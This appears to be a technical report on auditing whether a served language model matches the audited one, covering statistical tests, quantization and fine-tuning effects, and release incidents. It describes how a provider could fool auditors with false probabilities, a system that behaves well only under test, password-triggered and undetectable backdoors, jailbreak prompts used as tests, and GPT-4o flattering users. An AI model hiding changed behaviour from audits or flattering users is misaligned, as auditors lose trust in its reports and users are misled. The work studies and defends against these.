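The estimate relies on the probabilities that the provider reports for the deployed model. A dishonest provider could make every score 0 by serving customers a small model while sending the auditor probabilities computed with the audited model.

Even an honest provider's API may return probabilities only for text that the model has just written, and be unable to score a response that the auditor supplies. The auditor can then draw responses from the deployed model, take its reported probabilities, and compute the audited model's probabilities from the weights. This swaps the two models' roles, which works because the distance is the same in both directions. In either case, the reported probabilities must be the ones the software samples from, after it has applied the temperature and removed any unlikely tokens.

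The estimate also concerns an average over prompts, not the worst prompt. If the models differ on only one prompt in a million, a random sample of 18,400 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the difference.

An auditor who doubts the reported probabilities could compare them with how often each response occurs. This works for short answers such as "Yes" and "No". Long answers rarely occur twice, so their frequencies are poor estimates of their probabilities.

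### Samples alone

Identity testing means deciding from samples whether an unknown distribution equals a known one or is at least ε away from it. For k possible outcomes, the best tests need on the order of √k/ε² samples in the worst case to be right at least two-thirds of the time.

The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two who share a birthday. Suppose the audited model picks uniformly among k answers and the deployed model picks uniformly among half of them, but the auditor doesn't know which half. The distance between the two models is ½, but the samples look the same in both cases as long as every sampled answer is new. The auditor can tell the models apart only by how often answers repeat, and repeats become common after about √k samples.

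For answers of 50 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, the number of possible answers, k, is about 10²⁵⁵. With ε = 0.1, identity testing would take about 10¹³⁰ samples, far more than any auditor could collect. An auditor who lacks the weights and must sample both models would need even more.

An identity test may also reject a quantized model, however close it is to the audited one. A tolerant test must accept any model within a distance ε₁, reject any model at a distance of at least ε₂, and may do either in between. Counting repeated answers is not enough for a tolerant test. Suppose the audited model picks uniformly among a million answers, and the deployed model does the same except that 1% of the time it gives one particular answer. The distance is only about 0.01, but two samples from the deployed model agree about a hundred times as often as two samples from the audited one, so a test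 based on repeats would reject a model it should accept. With k possible outcomes, tolerant testing takes on the order of k/log k samples, which is nearly k.

Canonne and Rubinfeld's comparison of the two kinds of access shows how much reported probabilities help. The figures below are for 50-token answers and omit constant factors. They use ε = 0.1, except in the last row, which uses ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1.

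| Question | Samples alone | Samples and reported probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, or at least ε apart? (audited distribution known) | √k/ε², about 10¹³⁰ | 1/ε, or 10 |
| Equal, or at least ε apart? (neither distribution known) | the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε², about 10¹⁷² | 1/ε, or 10 |
| At most ε₁ apart, or at least ε₂ apart? | k/log k, about 10²⁵³ | 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)², or 400 |

The test behind the 1/ε entries draws responses from the audited model and checks whether the two models assign the same probability to each. If the distance is at least ε, the audited model has a chance of at least ε of giving a response that the deployed model is less likely to give, so 3/ε responses reveal a discrepancy with 95% probability. Any rounding in the deployed model would also produce a discrepancy, so a quantized model needs the tolerant version of the test.

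The sample counts are for worst-case distributions, and a real language model puts most of its probability on far fewer answers than the total possible. *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) describes an earlier result that replaces √k with a quantity that depends on how spread out the known distribution is. If the audited model chose between two equally likely tokens at every step, it would have about 10¹⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens, and identity testing with ε = 0.1 would take about three billion samples, which is conceivable but expensive for a single prompt.

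Auditors can also sort the responses into a few categories, such as refusals and everything else. With two categories (k = 2), a few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough. Sorting can't increase the difference between two distributions, so a difference in how often the categories occur proves that the models differ. Matching frequencies don't prove that the models are the same, since two models that refuse equally often may give quite different answers when they don't refuse.

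### One long run that the auditor cannot restart

These counts assume that the samples are independent. A deployed system with memory may not provide independent samples, and the auditor may get only one long sequence of outputs from a starting point that someone else chose. Theorists have studied this problem for Markov chains with visible states.

*Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) gives an example of two chains that an auditor may be unable to tell apart, however long the observed sequence. Each chain has seven states, split into a group of four and a group of three with no moves between them. The chains differ only in how they move within the group of four. If the run starts in the group of three, it stays there, and the auditor never sees the difference. A deployed system that settles into one mode at the start of a session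 would pose the same problem.

Daskalakis and colleagues therefore use a measure of difference that is 0 when the chains share such an inescapable group. For symmetric chains, in which moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back, their test needs about n/ε steps, where n is the number of states, plus a number that depends on how long the known chain takes to reach every state. Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett (2019), in *Testing Markov Chains Without Hitting*, removed that extra term, but their method needs about n/ε⁴ steps. It divides the states into well-connected clusters and only needs enough visits to one informative cluster. Fried and Wolfer (2021), in *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains*, extended this to a wider class of chains, provided that one chain visits each state about as often as the other does in the long run.

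Wolfer and Kontorovich use a stricter measure, which looks at the state where the two chains' next steps differ most. Their test first checks that the run visits each state about as often as the known chain would, then applies an ordinary identity test to the steps that follow each state. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the required length is

(1/π) · max(√n/ε², t)

where π is the long-run frequency of the known chain's rarest state and t is the time the known chain takes to forget where it started. Every term comes from the known chain, so the auditor can work out the length in advance without assuming anything about the deployed one except its set of states.

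The factor 1/π comes from considering the worst state instead of an average. With 100 equally common states and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 100,000 steps if the chain's state soon stops depending on where it started. If the rarest state occurs once in a million steps, the formula gives a billion. Testing a language model that used only the latest token would take about five billion tokens even if all tokens were equally common, and testing one that used the latest two would take about 2 · 10¹⁷.

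### The sequential probability ratio test

The task is easier if the auditor suspects one particular substitute and can compute both models' probabilities. The auditor can then run a sequential probability ratio test, reading the deployed model's output letter by letter, updating the likelihood ratio between the two models, and stopping once the ratio is extreme enough. For error rates of 5% in each direction, the auditor stops when the output is 19 times as probable under one model as under the other (when the natural logarithm of the ratio reaches ±2.94).

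Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, worked out how long the test takes when the states are hidden. In the long run, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises or falls at a constant average rate per letter, ℓ, which they call a likelihood exponent. For a small permitted error rate α, the test takes about (ln α)/ℓ letters on average (both ln α and ℓ are negative). When the letters are independent, −ℓ is the KL divergence per letter. For the two machines that output "a" with probability 0.50 and 0.57, this divergence is about 0.0099, and the test needs about 270 letters for 5% error rates.

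One of Darwin and Kiefer's examples uses recordings of brain activity during sleep from 51 healthy and 51 diseased people. Earlier researchers had fitted a five-state hidden Markov model to each group, with one observation every 30 seconds. Darwin and Kiefer estimate an exponent of about −0.008 from simulated runs. For an error rate of 1%, the formula then gives about 576 observations, a little under five hours of sleep.

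The exponent can depend on chance. A model with m states has at most m² + 1 exponents, and the first letter may determine which one applies. In one example, the first letter is "b" half the time, and the two machines behave identically from then on. The exponent is 0 in that case, and a test with strict enough thresholds never stops. If the output ever contains something that one of the machines cannot produce, the exponent is −∞ and the test stops at once. An auditor can check in polynomial time whether the test is certain to stop, but approximating the probability that the exponent is −∞ is PSPACE-hard, however rough the approximation.

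#### Machine A and the rounded machine B

Machines A and B produce short strings and stop, so the auditor has to collect many strings and add up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. The KL divergence between A and the rounded B is about 0.000034 nats per string. This gives the following average numbers of strings:

| Error rate in each direction | Sequential test | Best test with a fixed number of strings |
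|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 77,000 | about 160,000 |
| 1% | about 130,000 | about 320,000 |

An auditor who knows both machines exactly and only has to decide which one is running still needs on the order of 100,000 strings, even though the two machines have only three states in total. If the deployed machine reported its probabilities, the auditor could identify it with a single query, for the probability of the counterexample word "a".

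### Why a test that finds no difference proves little

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 strings from the rounded B and applies the best possible test for telling it from A, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test has a power of about 8%, so it finds no difference 92% of the time. It would find no difference 95% of the time if the strings came from A, so the auditor can't take that result as evidence that the deployed machine is A.

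Ordinary statistical tests start from the assumption that the models match and reject it only if the data show a difference. This gives a provider who wants to pass an incentive to collect as little data as possible. Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin, and the provider passes only if the data show that the difference is smaller. Drug regulators use this approach for generic medicines, requiring the manufacturer to show that the amount of the drug reaching the blood is close enough to that of the original product.

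The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. For refusal rates with a margin of two percentage points, one test must reject the hypothesis that the deployed model's rate is at least two points lower than the audited model's, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it is at least two points higher. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lying between −2 and +2 points.

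Suppose both models refuse 90% of the prompts in a test set. With 1,000 random prompts for each model, the interval extends 2.2 points on either side of the observed difference, so the provider fails even if the two observed rates are equal. With 3,900 prompts each, a provider whose two models have the same true rate passes about four times in five. The provider now gains from collecting more data. If the regulator cares only about a fall in refusals, one of the two tests is enough.

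The likelihood-based estimate of the distance fits the same scheme. With 15,000 responses, the true average distance exceeds the estimate by more than 0.01 with a probability of at most 5%. An estimate of 0.006 therefore supports a statistical certificate for ε = 0.016. (Someone has to choose the margin or ε before seeing the data. Otherwise a provider can simply pick the smallest margin that the model passes.)

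#### No failures in n tries

Tests often find no disagreement. An auditor might run both models at temperature 0 on 10,000 random prompts and get matching answers every time. If the models disagreed on a share p of all prompts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n tries would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. By this "rule of three", the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, which is 0.03% for 10,000 prompts.

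For 10,000 prompts with no failures, the limit is 0.03%. A service that answers ten million prompts a day could still give up to 3,000 answers a day that differ from the audited model's. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the auditor needs three million prompts without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of prompts.

The rule applies only to prompts drawn at random from the distribution the claim covers, so it doesn't protect against a user who searches for a prompt on which the deployed model misbehaves.

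### Rare inputs and hidden states

Engineers who test protocols and control software have long had to find differences that only a few inputs reveal. In conformance testing, the specification is a known finite-state machine and the implementation is a black box. Both are deterministic, so the current state and the input determine the output and the next state. A language model at temperature 0 is deterministic in the same way if the software running it always gives the same result for the same input.

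Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* why no finite set of tests can prove that a black box is equivalent to its specification without further assumptions. If the longest test has N inputs, the black box may follow the specification for N inputs and deviate afterwards. The tester therefore has to assume something about the black box, usually a limit on its number of states.

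*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) lists several other assumptions that are easy to overlook, including that the black box does not change during the test. It describes a "demonic" system that behaves well during testing and differently later. A provider who updates a model during an audit breaks this assumption even without bad intent.

Gaudel and colleagues cite an algorithm that constructs a test of length on the order of p · n³ for a specification with n states and p possible inputs. If the black box has no more states than the specification and can be reset reliably, then a box that passes is exactly equivalent to the specification, and the auditor doesn't need to look inside it. For 100 states and ten possible inputs, the test is about ten million inputs long.

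Extra states change this completely. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give the number of tests in the classic method as on the order of

n² · p^(e+1)

where e is the number of extra states that the black box may have. The method first brings the black box into each known state. It then tries every possible sequence of e + 1 inputs, and finally adds inputs that reveal which state the black box has reached. The middle step causes the exponential growth, and no method can avoid it in the worst case.

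The standard example is a combination lock. Suppose a turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A dishonest installer adds ten states that track how much of a secret sequence of 11 coins and pushes a visitor has entered. Any wrong input returns the turnstile to normal, so a test can reveal the change only if it contains the whole sequence. The formula gives about 8,000 tests for ten extra states and nearly nine trillion for 40.

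Small changes to a program can add many states. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a single new yes/no variable may double the number of states. For a machine with 100 states and two inputs, that could mean 100 extra states and more than 10³⁴ tests.

Vaandrager and Melse propose the more realistic assumption that a tester can reach every state of the black box by following one of a known set of scenarios and then adding at most k arbitrary inputs. Machines that satisfy this can have exponentially many extra states, and two widely used families of test methods already find every fault in them. The assumption suits accidental bugs, which are often a few steps away from normal use. It doesn't help against a lock whose combination is longer than k + 1 inputs, because it excludes such locks. Larrauri and Bloem assume more access. Their method handles combinations of components with up to a thousand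 states if the tester knows the other components of the system and can observe what passes between them and the black box.

For a language model, every token is a possible input. Three extra states are enough to record the first three tokens of a four-token password, and there are about 3 · 10²⁰ such passwords in Llama 3's vocabulary. If the provider chose the password at random, the chance that ten million random tokens contain it is about 4 in 10¹⁴. A deployed model with this password could pass every statistical test in this section, including one based on honestly reported probabilities.

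Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this limit applies to every efficient black-box test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under those assumptions, a provider can alter any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ.

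## What quantization, fine-tuning and patches do to behaviour

Most changes to a deployed model aren't attempts to deceive anyone. Researchers can measure the effect of such a change by running both versions on the same prompts with everything else fixed. In experiments on quantization, nearly every long answer is worded differently, and most of the differences are harmless. The harmful ones often appear in behaviour that the usual tests don't cover.

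### Nearly every reply changes

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, quantized three chat models of three to four billion parameters and gave each original and its quantized copy the same 562 harmful requests at temperature 0. Kaya also supplied the opening of a compliant reply, which makes refusal harder and should expose any weakening. Two of the originals produced exactly the same text when they answered 100 requests a second time, so differences between a copy and its original came from the weights. Another language model, the judge, labelled each reply as harmful or not.

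Storing weights in 8 bits is a mild form of quantization, and the 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals did. Their replies still differed:

| 8-bit copy compared with its original | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with different text | 92% | 65% | 93% |
| Replies with a different label | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Change in the share of harmful replies (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

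At temperature 0 a model gives only one reply to each prompt, so the total variation distance between two models on a prompt is 1 if their replies differ at all and 0 if they are identical. The average distance between Qwen2.5-3B and its 8-bit copy was 0.92 on these prompts. A regulator who demanded a distance of at most 0.01 between whole replies would reject this copy, even though its rate of harmful replies changed by less than a percentage point.

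The texts diverge so often because a model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the reply. If a copy prefers a different token at one position in 50, only about 8% of its 128-token replies will match the original's. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that at temperature 0, most of their quantized models diverged from the original wording less than a quarter of the way into the response. On two of their four writing tests, this usually happened almost immediately. The quantized models made about as many language errors as the originals. At higher temperatures, the distance between the two versions' output distributions can be smaller, because both spread their probability over many of the same replies, but it still grows with reply length.

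A useful certificate for a quantized model therefore has to cover specified behaviours, such as how often the model complies with harmful requests, and state whether its claim concerns individual prompts or a rate. An audit's finding that a model refuses one particular request may not hold even for an 8-bit copy, since 3 to 10% of the labels flipped in Kaya's test. That share is probably lower in ordinary use, because the supplied openings put many replies close to the border between complying and refusing. The rate of harmful replies was preserved much better than the individual labels.

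An equivalence test also needs fewer prompts when both models answer the same ones. In the previous section's example, showing that two refusal rates were within two percentage points of each other took 3,900 prompts per model, with separate prompts for each. With shared prompts, about 2,100 are enough if the two models' labels differ on 10% of them, and about 640 if they differ on 3%.

### Changes that cancel in the total

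If 100 of 1,000 answers change from unbiased to biased and another 100 change the other way, the overall score stays the same even though a fifth of the answers changed. Hua and colleagues looked for this pattern in ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model with five quantized copies, four at 4 bits and one at 8, on more than 85,000 questions about social groups.

On two tests with fixed answer options, 13 to 14% of answers flipped even where the overall score had not changed significantly. The figure was 21% on a test of longer conversations, but there a classifier decided which responses were biased. When a person checked the changes this classifier reported on other writing tests, 40% to 90% were real, depending on the test. The figures for fixed options are more reliable because they need no classifier. The answer is the option to which the model gives the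 highest average probability per token.

Flips were most common where a model had been nearly undecided between the options. On BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test for stereotypes, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with 6% of the most certain. When Hua and colleagues trained a small model to be more uncertain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the flips, though the training may also have changed the model in other ways.

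Within some groups, the changes did not cancel out. In one 4-bit copy of a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points, compared with 1.1 points across all the copies. In a 4-bit copy of the smallest model, the share of biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points, compared with 1.6 points across all the copies.

A small average distance would also not rule out large changes for a small group. BBQ has 29,238 questions with ambiguous context, and only 64 of them are about short people, so every answer about this group could change while the average distance stayed at 0.0022. A regulator who cares about a group has to name it in the claim and test enough prompts about it.

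Hua and colleagues found significant changes in the overall scores in about 2% of comparisons for the 8-bit copies and in 9 to 13% for the four kinds of 4-bit copy. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The scores were about as likely to improve as to get worse, which may explain why earlier studies of quantization and bias disagreed.

### Refusals at four bits

At 4 bits, the rates in Kaya's experiment also changed, in opposite directions for two of the models. When Kaya supplied the opening of the reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the requests, up from 18.0%. In a sample of replies that Kaya labelled by hand, the rise was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. In a separate test, the models began their own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training. 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of these,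 down from 45.0%, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop was not simply a gain in safety. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya tested whether these shifts were a response to the particular rounding error or to any disturbance of that size. He calculated the difference between each rounded weight and its original value, altered these differences, and added them to the original weights. Three versions shuffled the differences among neighbouring weights, and three replaced them with random noise of matching size. The effects of these six versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither significant. Reversing the sign of every difference tended to reverse the shift, and halving or doubling the differences changed it roughly in proportion.

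The direction of each shift therefore depended mainly on the specific rounding error. Two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently, as some of Kaya's did. One widely used 4-bit format did not change either model's rate. An auditor can't predict from the number of bits alone whether a copy still refuses what the audited model refused, so the auditor has to test the file that people will use.

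A common quick check on a quantized file measures how well it predicts text. With Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error halved, this measure worsened by only 0.005 nats per token, but the model's compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Over 128 tokens, 0.005 nats per token adds up to 0.64 nats. If this were the KL divergence between the two models, the total variation distance could still be as high as 0.57, about ten times the shift Kaya found. The measurement also used harmless prompts, so it puts no limit on how much behaviour can change on jailbreak prompts.

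### Stereotypes in compressed models

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested much larger models on open-ended writing. It covers Qwen3.6-27B at eight levels of precision, Gemma-4-31B at six, and Bonsai-27B, which its developer trained from Qwen3.6-27B to work with 1-bit weights. In the experiment, 320 prompts ask for advice, stories and posts about social groups in eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each language's prompts concern a different nationality, so the results can't separate the effect of the language from that of the content. Another 160 prompts ask the model to continue an article whose opening states a stereotype. Each model answered every prompt five times, and two judges from different companies labelled the answers.

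Ferrara measured the precision of each copy from its files instead of relying on its name. Quantizing software keeps some parts of a model at higher precision, so the copies sold as "3-bit" actually stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, and those sold as "2-bit" stored 2.22 and 2.79. The labels exaggerated the compression, by up to 44% in measured bits. (Ferrara's article on an earlier version of the work, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), states the opposite, that labels understate it.)

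At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its article continuations, and Gemma did so in 63.4%. From 8.5 down to 4.0 measured bits, this share changed by between −1.1 and +4.4 points. Below that came a gap in which Ferrara tested no copies, and then a collapse. The table compares each model with its full-precision original, in percentage points except for the columns on bits and repetition:

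| Model | Measured bits | Change in rebuttals | Answers that only repeat the opening | Change in endorsements, Claude as judge | Change in endorsements, Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | 26% | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | 53% | +0.3 | −7.5 |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | 0.1% | +16.9 | +5.0 |
| Bonsai (1-bit) | 1.13 | −28.4 | 5.6% | +20.4 | +17.4 |

The two Qwen copies lost most of their rebuttals because they often stopped writing and only repeated the opening. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often.

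Shorter checks revealed little of this. Qwen at 2.79 bits passed all of them (refusal of harmful requests, acceptance of harmless ones and multiple-choice bias), although a quarter of its continuations were just repetition. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of harmful requests. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell by 7.7 points, from which a careful tester could have told that something was wrong, but not that the model had begun to elaborate on stereotypes that its parent rejected.

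Ferrara's August article reported that compressed models produced stereotypes in 24 to 27% of open-ended answers while still passing short safety checks. The revised paper shows that full-precision models produce them about as often. On the multilingual prompts, one judge found endorsements of stereotypes in 29.5% of the original Qwen's answers and 29.8 to 32.1% of its compressed copies' answers. The other judge found them in 27.1% and 25.4 to 28.8%, respectively. An auditor who tested only the compressed model would have wrongly blamed compression for a real problem.

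Turning reasoning on or off when serving the model had a larger effect on responses to these prompts than quantization did. When Qwen reasoned before answering, its endorsement rate fell by 9.5 to 15.1 points with Claude as the judge. Gemma's fell by at most 1.8 points. If the list of permitted configurations doesn't specify whether reasoning is on, it could allow a bigger change in this behaviour than any tested copy at 4 bits or more showed.

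#### When the judge changes

The measured effect of compression on a model's bias depends partly on which judge scores the answers. The rise in Gemma's endorsements was 16.9 points with Claude's labels and 5.0 with Gemini's. On 80 answers from Qwen copies, Claude's overall endorsement rate was close to a human annotator's, but both judges counted too many answers as rebuttals. Ferrara therefore compares results only when the same judge scored them.

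In Ferrara's study, the model that scored the answers, Gemini, was also a deployed model, and its configuration changed during the study. When Ferrara had Gemini score 150 answers again a day later, it removed the "endorse" label from 24 of the 75 answers that had received it and added the label to none. The likely cause was the software through which Ferrara reached Gemini, which had updated itself between the two rounds and begun to add about 520 tokens of its own in front of each request.

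Ferrara found that no copy at 4 bits or more crossed the study's three-point limit, but cautions that this doesn't certify that the copies match, because the study did not test for equivalence. Kaya did test for equivalence. With the opening supplied, the judge scored the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B within five points of their originals.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Quantization increased refusal in some cases and decreased it in others. Further training tends to weaken refusal, even when the training data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe this as a known effect and suspect that most well-intentioned developers are unaware of it.

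*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after being trained on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, though training on harmful examples did more damage. A developer who trains a model on maths will naturally test its maths, and those tests would not reveal the loss of safety.

The size of the effect is clearer in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which fine-tuned models for one pass through Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The researchers then gave the models harmful requests with no jailbreak and scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. The average was 0.300 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.204 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.224 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. All three were substantially higher than before fine-tuning.

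Fine-tuned models still seem able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. In every one, a linear formula could still identify harmful requests from the model's internal activity. The tendency to refuse those requests weakened in some models but not in others. *DataShield* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing models before and after harmless fine-tuning. An auditor with white-box access who checked only for the internal signal could therefore pass a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

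The loss is hard to express as a single number. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores varied surprisingly when they made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can also change with the choice of safety benchmark and evaluator. Test results for one fine-tuned version are therefore weak evidence about another, even if the developer used the same data and nearly the same settings. To certify a fine-tuned model, someone has to test the version that will be released, including behaviour that the training was not meant to change.

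### Changes that developers discovered after release

A controlled experiment can identify a cause because only one thing differs between the two versions. Real updates often change several things at once, and the users and their prompts change too, so an incident seldom reveals how much each change contributed. But researchers can only test changes they think of, while incidents show which changes get past a company's own release process and how combined changes interact.

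OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began to restore an earlier version.

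OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed. OpenAI had tested several training changes separately, and each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The combined model's evaluation results before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

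Approving changes one at a time can miss the effect of combining them. If engineers test two changes separately against version 1, the results guarantee nothing about a model that contains both, so the combined version needs its own comparison with the audited one. Comparing each version with the one before it does give a guarantee. If version 2 is within 0.01 of version 1 in total variation distance, and version 3 is within 0.01 of version 2, then version 3 is within 0.02 of version 1 by the triangle inequality.

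InfoQ reports that three bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for a different context window, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, a misconfiguration, corrupted the output of some servers from 25 August, affecting Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third, a compiler bug in the step that picks out the most likely tokens, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

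Each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints pointed to no single cause. On 12 September, more than two weeks after the output corruption began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. A partial fault like the routing error is easy to miss when checking only a few requests. If 84% of requests are still handled correctly, the average distance from the intended service is at most 0.16, however bad the remaining answers are.

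Anthropic's problems with its coding product in spring 2026 show that tests can miss a bug introduced by a small patch if they do not use the deployed configuration. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions where staff might have noticed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

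Anthropic's engineers investigated the system prompt with an experiment much like the researchers', removing one line at a time and repeating a broad set of evaluations. They found that the line asking for short messages had done harm. Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the product's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the exact version customers receive.

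## Testing a served model from outside

Most auditors of a commercial service can only send it prompts and read the replies. Since 2024, researchers have built several tests for auditors in this position and tried them on real services. The newer tests are good at detecting when a service runs a different model from the one it advertises. They are much less reliable at detecting small changes to the advertised model, and several also flag honest providers.

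### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues published Model Equality Testing in 2024. It asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model:

1. Choose some prompts, say 25. Draw ten replies to each from the audited model and ten from the API, with the same settings.
2. Compare replies to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the "string kernel", a measure of similarity. It is the counterpart of the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ.
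3. Average the similarity over pairs within the first set, over pairs within the second, and over pairs with one reply from each. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. Draw two fresh sets from the audited model, compute the MMD between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these MMDs that are at least as large as the one for the API. If it is below 5%, flag the API.

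An auditor who can't draw that many replies from the audited model can instead shuffle the existing replies between the two sets, though the test may lose some statistical power.

Suppose every reply is "yes" or "no", and the audited model replies "yes" 50% of the time while the deployed model does so 90% of the time. Two replies from the audited model agree with probability 0.50, two from the deployed model with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 · 0.50 = 0.32. If the two models matched, all three probabilities would be equal and the MMD would be 0.

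Counting the positions where two replies have the same token works with small samples because long replies are almost never identical but often match in a few places. However, the MMD then only adds up the differences in token frequencies at each position and ignores how tokens at different positions are related. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. They have no replies in common, yet the MMD between them is 0, so passing this test would not prove equivalence even with unlimited samples.

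In simulations, five Llama and Mistral models continued Wikipedia excerpts for up to 50 tokens. With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. It had much less power against 16-bit copies when the reference ran at 32-bit precision. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

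Cai and colleagues had less success detecting quantization. For a smaller model, the test's power against an 8-bit copy stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is what a test that ignored the data would achieve. They also trained text classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models. The classifiers could not tell 8-bit copies from their originals better than chance, although earlier researchers using the same set-up had told different models apart about 98% of the time. Quantization changes the wording of most individual replies, as Kaya found, but it seems to leave a model's general style unchanged.

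#### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. Many providers run models at 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Eleven of the 31 failed. Each test cost a dollar or less.

All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. By the MMD, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies also varied less than the reference's. A lower temperature than the auditors requested could explain this, even if the weights were unchanged. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, had disclosed that it quantized models, and its endpoints passed every test.

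The audit showed that a third of the endpoints gave a different distribution of replies, but it could not show why. Both the test and the audit are now out of date, since the models are two years old and one of the companies closed the endpoints in question that August. Artificial Analysis's comparison of endpoints is much more recent, but it measures accuracy on benchmarks, not the distribution of replies.

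### The problem of permitted configurations

Honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They choose their own default temperature and cut off unlikely tokens at different points. Some apply a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written, and some add a default system prompt. Few document these choices. Each choice changes the distribution of replies, so a strict equality test with enough power will flag every one.

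Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, measured how often a genuine model is flagged when its settings differ from those used to collect the references. They served five models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and retrieved documents, and compared the replies with references collected beforehand. Model Equality Testing flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials, compared with only one of 16 when the settings matched. It also flagged all 60 substitutions in the varied trials, but this is weak evidence that it can detect substitution, because it flagged nearly every genuine model under the same conditions.

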